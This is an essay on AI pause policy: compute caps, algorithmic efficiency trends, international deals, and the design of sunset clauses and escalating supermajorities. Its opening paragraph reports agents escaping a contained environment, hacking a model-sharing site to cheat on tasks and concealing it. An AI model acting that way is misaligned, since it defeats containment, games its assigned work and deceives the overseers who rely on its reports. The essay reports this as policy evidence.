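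But events since 2023 have made the regulator's decision harder. Barnett thought in 2023 that the fear of deceptive AI was sound in theory but gave little solid basis for an indefinite delay. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, the agents did this to cheat on their assigned tasks and concealed their misbehaviour. The incident weakens Barnett's reason for relative calm, but it makes his prediction of a long pause more plausible, because an official who has to approve the next system now has a real case to think about.

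Barnett also expected people to fear ending a pause. Factories would keep making better chips during the pause, and developers could use all that new computing power at once when it ended. Capabilities might then jump almost overnight, a problem known as an overhang. This risk would make people hesitate to lift the pause, and each extension would make the eventual jump larger.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who argued against a pause in the same debate, calculated that if the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. She thought almost all the risk of catastrophe came from sudden jumps, because they leave people no time to watch how a system behaves and correct it. Lifting the pause in stages would help, but she doubted governments would do so once the issue had become part of a culture war.

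However, a laboratory that resumes after a pause does not have to use all its computing power. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory whose computing power doubles every six months and which normally spends half of it on making its AI more capable. After a one-year pause, it has four times as much computing power, so it can follow its old path a year late with an eighth of the total. If it used half instead, research at each level of capability would go twice as fast as before the pause. After a five-year pause, it would go 32 times as fast. An orderly restart is therefore possible, but it requires keeping a regulator after the pause to stop laboratories from going faster.

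Barnett also expected some people to support the ban whatever the state of safety research, because they feared for their jobs or simply liked the status quo. Sanders's data centre bill already fits this prediction, since it ties the end of its moratorium to electricity bills and union jobs, among other things. Officials might also delay lifting a ban because they feared being blamed for doing so too early.

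Finally, Barnett argued that enforcement would have to become more intrusive. He reasoned from an estimate of the human brain's computation that about 10^24 operations should eventually be enough to train human-level AI, an amount that cost roughly $1 million in 2023. Scher and colleagues propose the same figure as the cap in their treaty, so if Barnett was right, the cap would eventually allow the systems it is supposed to prevent. He thought only a global police state could keep a ban in force for more than a few decades.

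One reader replied that people and states would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted totalitarianism. That seems right for most democracies, and it makes Barnett's last point a reason to expect the pause to end early.

Belrose also worried that a pause would slow safety research. A pause in 2023 would have limited researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. In her view, they had achieved very little before 2020, when they had nothing like a general AI system to study. If she was right, a pause would delay the research that was supposed to end it. Her objection is weaker now because a pause would leave researchers with far better models, which can do some of the research. It still applies to dangers that appear only in systems more capable than the pause allows.

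### A cap that catches less each year

How intrusive enforcement would have to become depends on how fast the computation needed for training falls. Suppose reaching a given level of AI capability takes 10^26 operations today, and better algorithms and data cut that to a third each year. After five years, the same capability would take about 4 × 10^23 operations (10^26 divided by 3^5, or 243). A law that capped training at 10^25 operations would block the original training run, but developers could legally reach the same capability after just over two years.

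The usual estimate until recently was threefold a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Its author admits that this guess might change from day to day. The table applies these rates to the same example, using the two caps from the Sanders and Casar bill and Scher and colleagues' treaty.

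| Yearly fall in operations needed | Needed after five years | Time until the run fits under a 10^25 cap | Time until it fits under a 10^24 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10^23 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 10^21 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 50-fold | 3 × 10^17 | 7 months | 14 months |

Some evidence supports the upper part of this range. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fits trends to the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation. It finds that the computation needed halves about every two months. Progress may also have sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines how well OpenAI's models predict unseen text after the first stage of training. Their error has fallen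 about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. This can't be converted directly into a yearly saving, because OpenAI also spent more on computation, but it suggests that estimates from older data may be too low.

The fastest rates seem unlikely to last for five years, since a single modern AI chip could do the 3 × 10^17 operations in the last row in well under an hour. The estimates also mostly measure how little compute developers need to repeat what somebody has already done, often by training on a stronger model's output. A pause would mainly aim to prevent abilities that no model yet has, and the compute needed for those may fall more slowly.

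A cap might slow progress in algorithms too. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two innovations may account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023, and both helped more in larger training runs. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the study's experiments, it was about 6 times as efficient as an older design in small runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. So some of the apparent progress in algorithms came from companies' growing budgets, and that part would fade if they stopped growing.

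This matters to governments choosing what to restrict. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls the finding moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress would fail without limits on computation. But the experiments were tiny, and applying their results to today's models means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also suspects that better data explains much of the progress, and a cap on computation would not stop people from improving their data.

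The number of chips matters as much to inspectors as the number of operations. If the computation needed to train a given model falls threefold a year, a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). At that rate, a training run that needed 10,000 chips at the start would fit on 16, the most that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, after almost six years. At tenfold a year, it would take less than three. The price of a given amount of computing power also falls by a factor of about 1.3 a year, so more people could afford the chips.

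To keep the cap covering the same systems, governments would have to lower it regularly and inspect ever smaller groups of computers. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, unlike Matthew Barnett, wants governments to keep the option of a halt. In *The Closing Window* (2026), he expects that they would need to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. They might track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Internet providers might have to look for traffic patterns that suggest many small clusters are training one model together.

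Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if these trends continued. They do not know whether anybody could monitor those computers, and they think it would be morally wrong to try. Governments would have plenty of warning if the threefold fall stayed steady, but they might have almost none if there were a sudden breakthrough.

An AI pause would therefore differ from the emergency powers that legislatures have renewed for decades. The British Parliament could keep the 1974 terrorism powers by voting for much the same text each time. To keep an AI pause working, legislators would probably have to approve broader inspection powers at each renewal, and new powers are easier to refuse than existing ones are to remove. If legislators did refuse, the pause would remain law but prevent less and less AI development.

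Starting a pause late would make it even harder to enforce. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, inspectors must also check what people do with much smaller machines. The developer could offer to delete the model, but nobody knows how to verify that every copy is gone.

### How long would be too long?

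A pause can end on its promised date and still be too short, so extending it past that date can be worthwhile. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) suggests judging this by comparing the drawbacks and benefits of each extra year of delay. Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. Carlsmith assumes a yearly chance of about 0.1% that some other disaster, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation. If safe superintelligence could end both risks, another year of waiting would be worth it only if it cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by enough. That means at least about 0.1 percentage points for somebody who cares mainly about future generations, and about 1 percentage point for somebody who cares mainly about people alive today.

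Suppose a year of safety research lowers the risk from 10% to 8%. Almost anyone using this test would continue the pause. If a later year lowers it only from 1.3% to 1.1%, people who put future generations first would still wait, while people who put those now alive first would resume development. Carlsmith thinks research could easily pass the test for some years, though perhaps not for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts only people now alive and generally finds that a delay is worthwhile for at most a few years. Both calculations assume that superintelligence would bring enormous medical benefits. If it would save fewer lives, the case for waiting longer is stronger.

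By this reasoning, a law that requires formal proof of safety, or nearly complete agreement among experts, could keep a pause in force long after it stopped being worthwhile. Carlsmith warns advocates against such high standards because they don't account for what is lost by waiting.

In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, the campaign group PauseAI accepts that a pause could make all AI development taboo, and proposes to prevent this by "clearly stating under what conditions AI development should resume". Development would resume once people could build provably safe AI and there was broad technical and democratic agreement that they knew how. Until then, the pause would cover only large, general models, and a regulator could approve some training runs so that researchers could learn from bigger systems.

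Stating the conditions for ending a pause would help with part of the problem, because politicians who wanted to keep the ban to protect jobs would have to admit that they were changing its purpose. But a condition shortens a pause only if somebody can meet it, and PauseAI has chosen provable safety, a standard that Matthew Barnett thought companies might not meet for decades. A supporter could reply that this is the right standard for a technology that might kill everyone. Perhaps it is, but choosing it means accepting a very long pause, so critics are right to expect one.

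PauseAI's limits on scope are also out of date. One of its criteria covers any model that developers expect to exceed GPT-4, which the best models passed long ago. Today it would restrict far more ordinary development than the phrase "only the largest models" suggests. PauseAI also expects that private groups could not secretly train human-level AI until at least a decade after the big companies could. That looks optimistic, because if the computation required fell tenfold a year, it would fall ten-billion-fold in a decade.

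Carlsmith prefers restraint at every stage to a single pause that ends for good. A developer would need approval for each new level of capability, and the standard could change if unapproved projects began to catch up. This should avoid both an endless halt and a sudden restart, but it requires a regulator with no obvious end date. To keep the regulator from becoming entrenched, Carlsmith suggests splitting its powers among several bodies and adding sunset clauses.

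### What would break a pause early

Commercial pressure against a pause is unusually strong. In September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering. AI stocks fell the week the leading companies called for a slowdown. Martin cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5% of American national output in 2027. A halt could hurt pension funds and construction workers as well as the AI companies, and some of them would probably ask Congress to end it.

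Peter Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint as they already lobby against milder rules, possibly with the help of their own persuasive AI systems. He mentions one AI company that apparently funded an AI-written news site to discredit its critics. He also expects opposition from people who rely on AI at work or as a companion. A pause that let them keep using existing models would lose less of their support.

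Polls suggest the public would put up some resistance to ending a pause too soon. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports a survey in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, and the figure might fall if a pause began to affect people's savings.

Governments have another reason to end a pause, because advanced AI could bring military power. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cites the Chinese company Alibaba, which has announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion in developing superintelligence. A war, or the threat of one, would make both countries even less willing to pause.

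People often describe this rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks it may be less hopeless and gives an invented example. If your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction. If the rival country does, the chance is 60%, and if both hold back, it is 10%. If you expect the rival to race, racing lowers the risk from 60% to 50% and may give your country control of the future. But if you expect the rival to wait, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so waiting is better.

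Two governments that trusted each other could keep a pause going out of self-interest, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. But both governments must believe that AI could cause human extinction. A government that dismisses this risk will race regardless, and one that suspects its rival of dismissing it may race too.

A pause could also lose its effect without anybody breaking it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set limits based partly on pretraining loss, the prediction error after the first stage of training. They would cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed shared measures but noted that pretraining loss does not cover the second stage, reinforcement learning.

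*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example of progress that a limit on pretraining would miss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Under such a limit, laboratories would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning and could use the waiting time to find better training methods, so their systems would become more powerful while they kept to the agreement.

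A short pause might not be enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that researchers, even with AI helping them, are only a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Amodei, to whom he is responding, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and thinks the right choices can make the risk very small. If Lifland is right, a two-year pause would be too short even if it ended on schedule.

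### One country, two powers or the whole world

A pause by the United States alone would probably end too soon. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long a leading country could pause before a rival caught up. In its example, the rival starts six months behind but needs twelve months to catch up. At first, about 81% of the rival's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes. The American government would have perhaps a year before it faced an equal, and officials would feel pressure to end the pause well before then.

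Even people who want an AI pause make plans for ending it. Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development, as slowly as it could without losing the race.

In countries without leading AI companies, a national ban could easily last for decades. Like California's ban on new reactors at a time when no utility wanted to build one, it would stop few planned projects. It would also do little to prevent a catastrophe that began in another country.

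If the United States and China paused together, neither would fall behind openly, but each would have to watch for cheating. In Gan's model, a deal survives while the monitoring needed to deter a secret restart costs no more than either country gains from the deal. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a cheat could advance faster with every month that passes. The time the rival needs to reach the frozen frontier drops from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years. The other side then has less time to respond, and deterrence requires more monitoring. These are the dates at which the deal stops being worth its cost:

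| Version of the deal | Lasts until |
|---|---|
| Basic example | Month 18.9 |
| Both sides also do matching, verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |

The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year joint pause, from 2035 to 2040, but none of these versions lasts even three years. The exact months mean little because Gan assumed how much each government values cooperation and took several other figures from the project's guesses. The mechanism is more convincing, and it suggests that a deal would last longer if it also limited the supply of new chips, a limit PauseAI supports.

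Rival powers might find it as hard to resume AI development together as to pause it. Inside one country, a neutral regulator can read a company's secret plans and judge whether its next system is safe. Carlsmith doubts that an international body could do this for rival powers, because each would assume that the inspectors were passing its secrets to the other. Both governments might then refuse to submit anything for approval, leaving no agreed way to end the pause. But either country could still withdraw, as the Soviet Union did from the nuclear test moratorium in 1961. A two-power pause is therefore more likely to collapse than to become permanent, though it might formally remain in force for a while.

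Matthew Barnett's fear applies best to a global ban. If every country with enough chips joined, no government could point to a rival outside the ban that was about to overtake it. Any major power could probably block the restart, and the enforcement body would have inspectors everywhere. Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power. No neutral party stands above the great powers, so whoever approves new AI systems might end up controlling them. The opposite risk, that democracies give up their lead to authoritarian states, would be smaller if the ban stopped every country's progress, but it would return if approving new systems required sharing the leader's secrets.

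Even a global ban could still work for only a limited time, because training a given system would require less and less computation. Carlsmith thinks that a large coalition could keep dangerous systems from appearing for at least a few years by controlling computing power, and possibly much longer, but he is much more doubtful about decades. He calculates that if the computation required halved every eight months, a group with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years. At Epoch AI's best guess of how fast the requirement falls, catching up would take one year.

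Governments could stop such a group only by policing research itself, which would require surveillance that Carlsmith finds much scarier than inspections of data centres. A global ban could keep working for too long only if its members accepted that surveillance. If they refused, the ban might well remain in force, but small laboratories would eventually be able to train the systems it was meant to prevent.

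## Which rules make a temporary measure more likely to end?

The drafters of a temporary law can decide whether extending it or ending it will require a vote, and how large a majority that vote will need, even though they can't control how frightened voters will be in five years or how hard companies will lobby.

Under the US National Emergencies Act, Congress is supposed to consider every six months whether to end each emergency. Ackerman (2004), in *This Is Not a War*, observed that Congress had utterly failed to do so and that the emergencies stayed in force anyway. If an emergency lapsed without a vote of approval, the president would have to ask Congress for one.

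In 2019, Senator Mike Lee introduced the ARTICLE ONE Act, which would have ended most new emergencies after 30 days unless both houses of Congress approved them. Congress would also have had to approve each yearly renewal. Committees in both houses backed similar bills in 2024, but no such bill has become law.

The border emergency of 2019 would probably have ended under Lee's bill, which would have required Donald Trump to win a majority in Congress to keep it. Both houses voted to end the emergency, and it survived only because Trump vetoed their resolution. Weitzman (2021) also cites polls in which most Americans disapproved of it.

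However, the bill exempts emergencies that rest only on the main sanctions statute, as most American emergencies do. The exemption is practical because presidents declare or renew so many emergencies that each house would otherwise have to hold almost one approval vote a week. Members would probably pass the renewals in batches without reading them. More votes make a measure more likely to end only if legislators treat each vote as a real decision.

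### A majority that has to keep growing

The Roman Republic set a limit that nobody could extend. In a crisis the Senate could ask the consuls, the two chief magistrates, to appoint a dictator for at most six months, and a consul could not appoint himself. Ackerman counts about 90 dictators in three centuries, none of whom overstayed. (Sulla and Caesar, who did, revived the title long after the old office had fallen out of use.)

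Poland's constitution similarly limits an emergency to 90 days, with a single extension of up to 60. Ackerman thought this a mistake, because the powers end even if the danger is at its worst, and the government may then break the law. In 2021 Poland's government lawfully got around the limit. It had declared an emergency along the border with Belarus, which thousands of migrants were trying to cross, and had used its one extension. Parliament then changed the ordinary border law to let the interior minister still keep most outsiders away, which he did until the following summer.

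Ackerman wanted something between a limit that nobody can extend and one that a bare majority can extend forever. Under what he calls a supermajoritarian escalator, an emergency can continue for as long as the danger does, but each extension is harder to win:

| Stage of the emergency | Votes needed in the legislature |
|---|---|
| First week, or two weeks if the legislature is not sitting | None |
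| Next two or three months | A simple majority |
| Next two months | 60% |
| Next two months | 70% |
| Every two months after that | 80% |

An emergency would reach the 80% vote after six or seven months, and Ackerman expected nearly all emergencies to end by about then. At that stage, 21 of 100 senators could stop it. A legislator afraid of looking weak could vote for the emergency in the first weeks, when it would pass anyway, then vote against it six months later and point to that earlier support. The president would know from the start that he would need his opponents' votes, so he would have a reason to use the powers gently.

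It would also give him a reason to hide abuses, so Ackerman would give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, along with immediate access to all government documents. His proposal would also close the loophole that President Sisi used in Egypt, where he declared a new emergency soon after the previous one expired. If an emergency lapsed at the 80% stage, a new one would also need an 80% vote, and the requirement would return to a simple majority gradually, in two-month steps.

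### Objections to the escalator

In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) expected the public to see each new declaration as a "fairly empty political exercise", especially after a few false alarms. Ackerman answered that using emergency powers creates opponents. Under his plan, the police could hold suspects for 45 days on evidence that would not normally be enough, and innocent people would complain to their representatives after their release. This argument is good for detention but weaker for an AI pause, since most voters would hardly notice the burden, although the companies would certainly complain.

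Tribe and Gudridge also cited work by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on how people who largely agree tend to talk one another into more extreme positions while doubters keep quiet. Tribe and Gudridge feared that a supermajority rule could make this worse, with legislators rushing to join the growing consensus. Ackerman replied that Sunstein's experiments were about juries, and that politicians spend their careers listening to competing arguments. He added that nobody thinks the two-thirds rule for overriding a veto makes overrides more likely. Ackerman's argument seems stronger.

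He has more trouble answering their complaint that the powers in his plan are too broad and end too soon. Preventing attacks depends on patient work such as translating and sharing intelligence, so modest permanent powers may be more useful to the security services than sweeping ones that last a few months. A cap on training compute raises the same problem, because inspectors have to keep counting chips for as long as the cap lasts.

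Another critic, the legal scholar David Cole, pointed out that Congress usually supports the president in a crisis. Ackerman agreed, and said this was why legislators should write the rules in a calm period. But Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, argued that Ackerman's view of politics undermines his own proposal, because if politicians exploit panic as readily as he believes, it is hard to see why they would adopt the escalator or keep it after the next attack. Ackerman had already conceded that a frightened majority might repeal it or bypass it with another law.

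In the United States, the escalator would bind Congress only if it were in the Constitution. If an ordinary statute required 70% support to extend an emergency, a later Congress with only 55% support could pass a new law continuing the emergency and send it to the president. The statute would still make the extension more awkward.

Even then, anyone with enough support to amend the Constitution could remove the rule. When Hungary's parliament let Viktor Orbán rule by decree in March 2020, 137 of its 199 members voted in favour. That would have met a 60% threshold but fallen three votes short of a 70% one. However, Orbán's supporters also had the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution, so they could have removed the rule first.

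### South Africa's stricter rule, and the looser law beside it

South Africans lived under emergency rule for most of the late 1980s, and their democratic constitution makes emergencies hard to prolong. In the text on Acts Online, the first extension needs a majority of the National Assembly's members, and every later one needs 60%. The Assembly must hold a public debate before it extends an emergency, according to ICT Policy Africa's *Chapter 2*, and courts can rule on whether the emergency is valid.

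Ackerman called this a breakthrough but thought that 60% was too low. The African National Congress had won 266 of the Assembly's 400 seats in 1999, so it could have extended an emergency indefinitely on its own. It won only 159 in 2024 and would now need other parties' votes.

Nobody knows how well the clause works, because no government has declared an emergency under it. When Covid-19 arrived, ministers used the Disaster Management Act instead. Under that Act, a state of disaster lapses after three months, but a single minister can extend it by a month at a time, any number of times and without a vote in parliament (section quoted in Constitutional Court of South Africa, *Democratic Alliance v Minister of Co-operative Governance and Traditional Affairs and Others*, 2026). The state of disaster that began in March 2020 lasted until April 2022, which took more than 20 extensions. In that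 time the government closed schools, restricted the sale of alcohol and confined people to their homes.

The Democratic Alliance, then the official opposition, argued that this was a state of emergency without the safeguards. In February 2026 the court rejected its case by six votes to three. According to the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Post Judgment Media Summary* (2026), the majority reasoned that a state of emergency lets the government override some constitutional rights, whereas in a state of disaster it must still justify every restriction in the ordinary way. Courts had struck down many Covid rules that failed this test. The three dissenting judges thought that lawsuits were too slow and expensive to replace parliamentary approval, and that a rule might do its damage before a court decided the case.

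Both sides have a point, but the case shows that a government may avoid a strict exit rule by using a looser law. Ackerman expected this problem in the United States and wrote that a new emergency statute would be pointless unless Congress also cut back the older laws that gave the president as much power with fewer conditions.

### Does it help to have a review first?

Legislators who vote on a renewal need to know whether the measure has worked, but often don't. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022), in *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, describe sunset clauses in emergency laws as "remarkably ineffective". They cite an international study that found anti-terrorism laws hardly ever expire. Most of the temporary laws in the Israeli count did expire, but that count covered laws of every kind, and terrorism laws are a much harder test of sunset clauses.

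Molloy and colleagues blame poor drafting and superficial reviews. Review debates are often short and thinly attended, and legislators may lack good information. In a foreword, the political scientist and peer Philip Norton adds that an end date can weaken the first debate too, because members take a lot on trust when they expect to look at the law again. If the later review is perfunctory, nobody ever examines the law properly. Molloy had argued in *Approach with Caution* (2021) that sunset clauses without effective reviews can make it easier for governments to obtain emergency powers, and then fail to stop those powers from becoming normal.

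They propose that the law require an independent reviewer to report to the legislature before it votes. Molloy and colleagues also recommend clauses that make officials collect information from the day the law takes effect, since a reviewer who starts in the final year can't recover information that nobody recorded.

Independent reviews have a mixed record of ending temporary measures. In 1987 Viscount Colville, who reviewed Britain's temporary terrorism powers for the government, advised it to drop exclusion orders. Ministers kept them, and Parliament renewed them for about another decade. In the United States, an official privacy board reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which the bulk collection of phone records made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Congress ended the programme the next year.

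The privacy board had advantages that Colville lacked. Edward Snowden's leaks had caused a scandal, the law was about to expire, and the law's critics had enough votes to block a simple extension. Colville faced a government with a large majority, which could ignore him. A good report probably matters most when the vote is already close.

A reviewer of an AI pause would have an unusually hard job, because the main question is what would have happened without the pause. But some useful facts would be fairly easy to collect, such as how many training runs inspectors had stopped and whether the safety research meant to justify the delay had progressed. The reviewer could also tell legislators whether training had become so efficient that the cap no longer prevented much.

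### End dates for the ban and for its inspectors

A fixed end date would let companies stockpile chips and start a very large training run as soon as the ban expired. Legislators could discourage this by raising the cap on the size of training runs in steps. If the cap doubled every six months after the ban expired, the largest legal run would be 16 times the old limit after two years, so a company could not use its whole stockpile at once.

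Somebody would have to enforce those steps, so the inspectorate would need to outlast the ban. If both ended on the same date, the inspectors would leave just as the companies restarted. An inspectorate with no end date would remain until legislators repealed it. A sensible compromise might be for the inspectorate to expire two years after the ban, when the last step was complete.

This would need two votes, but Ackerman wanted only one. Cole had suggested giving different emergency powers different time limits, because each is useful for a different length of time. Ackerman accepted this in the abstract but insisted on a single vote on the whole package every two months. He feared that if politicians could extend some powers and end others, voters would lose track of who was responsible, and agencies would quietly save the powers they liked.

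The PATRIOT Act renewals suggest the opposite danger, because they usually extended the unused lone wolf power along with two other powers. An AI law with one expiry date for the ban and another for the inspectors would still be simple enough for voters to follow.

American states have the most experience with putting end dates on agencies. Legislative staff or auditors usually review each agency every 4 to 12 years, and the agency closes unless the legislature renews it. In several of the states that Baugus and Bose studied in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, most of the agencies and statutes reviewed survived, many with changes. Baugus and Bose see the reviews mainly as a bargaining tool. State legislators tend to work part-time and know less about an agency than its staff do, but they can make the agency listen by threatening to let it expire.

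An end date would therefore be more likely to change how an AI inspectorate behaved than to close it. That could still be useful, because legislators could make renewal depend on, for example, faster approvals or a promise to stop inspecting small research groups.

Legislatures can also lose interest in sunset laws. South Dakota suspended its sunset law in 1979, according to the Council of State Governments' *Summary of Sunset Legislation* (2023). Another state ended automatic expiry in 1992, so its agencies now continue unless the legislature passes a bill to close them.

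Molloy and colleagues describe a more durable arrangement in Australia, where most regulations expire after ten years unless ministers remake them or postpone the expiry date. A review found that this worked well overall. But few of those regulations are as contentious as a ban on AI development, and letting an obsolete rule expire rarely does a minister any harm.

### A five-year cap reaches its last day

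Suppose a country has capped training compute for five years and created an inspectorate to enforce the cap. Its parliament has one chamber with 200 members. As the five years run out, 100 members want to keep the cap for another year and 100 want to end it. A tied motion fails, as in most parliaments.

Suppose 100 members support the cap, 100 oppose it, and a motion needs 101 votes to pass. If the cap lapses by default, its supporters must propose a renewal, which fails, so the cap ends. If the cap continues by default, its opponents must propose a repeal, which also fails, so the cap stays.

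Suppose the original act counts as the first vote under the rising supermajority rule. The renewal at year five then needs 60%, the next needs 70% and every later one needs 80%. The cap ends, as it would under the ordinary lapse rule, but its supporters are 20 votes short instead of one.

The size of that gap would affect the bargaining. A side that is one vote short can offer a wavering member something small, such as a slightly higher cap or a renewal of six months instead of a year. A side that is 20 votes short would have to rewrite the law, unless a serious accident changed many minds at once. Under continuation by default, opponents need the extra vote, so AI companies would have to win over a member. Under either of the other rules, the companies would only have to keep existing opponents from switching sides.

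The next table shows what happens at other levels of support, assuming that nobody changes sides and that parliament votes every year.

| Members who want to keep the cap | Lapses by default | Continues by default | Rising supermajorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 200 | Ends at year 5 | Ends at year 5 | Ends at year 5 |
| 100 | Ends at year 5 | Continues | Ends at year 5 |
| 110 | Continues | Continues | Ends at year 5 |
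| 130 | Continues | Continues | Ends at year 6 |
| 150 | Continues | Continues | Ends at year 7 |
| 170 | Continues | Continues | Continues |

Whether a measure needs a majority vote to renew it or a majority vote to repeal it matters only when the vote is tied. The choice would matter more often in a country where more than one body can block legislation. If the US House wanted to keep a cap and the Senate wanted to end it, a cap that needed renewal would lapse and one that needed repeal would survive, however large the majority in either house.

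Rising supermajorities make a much bigger difference. With 130 members in favour, the cap would end after six years even though nearly two-thirds of parliament still thought it necessary. Ackerman would accept that result for detention without proper evidence, because he thought the injustice grew with every month and expected the need for reassurance to fade. The danger an AI cap guards against might be as great in year six, or greater if companies had been stockpiling chips. The escalator therefore seems better suited to the inspectorate's most intrusive powers, such as searching private premises, than to the cap.

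The tie would also affect the inspectorate. If the inspectorate's own end date were year seven, it could supervise the restart after the cap lapsed, but would then close unless one of the 100 opponents of the cap decided to keep some monitoring. If the cap continued by default, the inspectorate would still need money, and most parliaments vote on spending every year. The 100 members who had failed to repeal the cap could refuse to fund the inspectors, which would leave the cap in force with nobody to check whether companies obeyed it.

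With a relaxation condition of the kind Finke studied, parliament might not need to vote on the cap, provided it had agreed on the test five years earlier and trusted whoever judged it. Otherwise, an independent review in year four might persuade the member with the deciding vote. The review would need to appear several months before the deadline, because companies would not wait for the vote to decide whether to hire staff and reserve electricity for a large training run.
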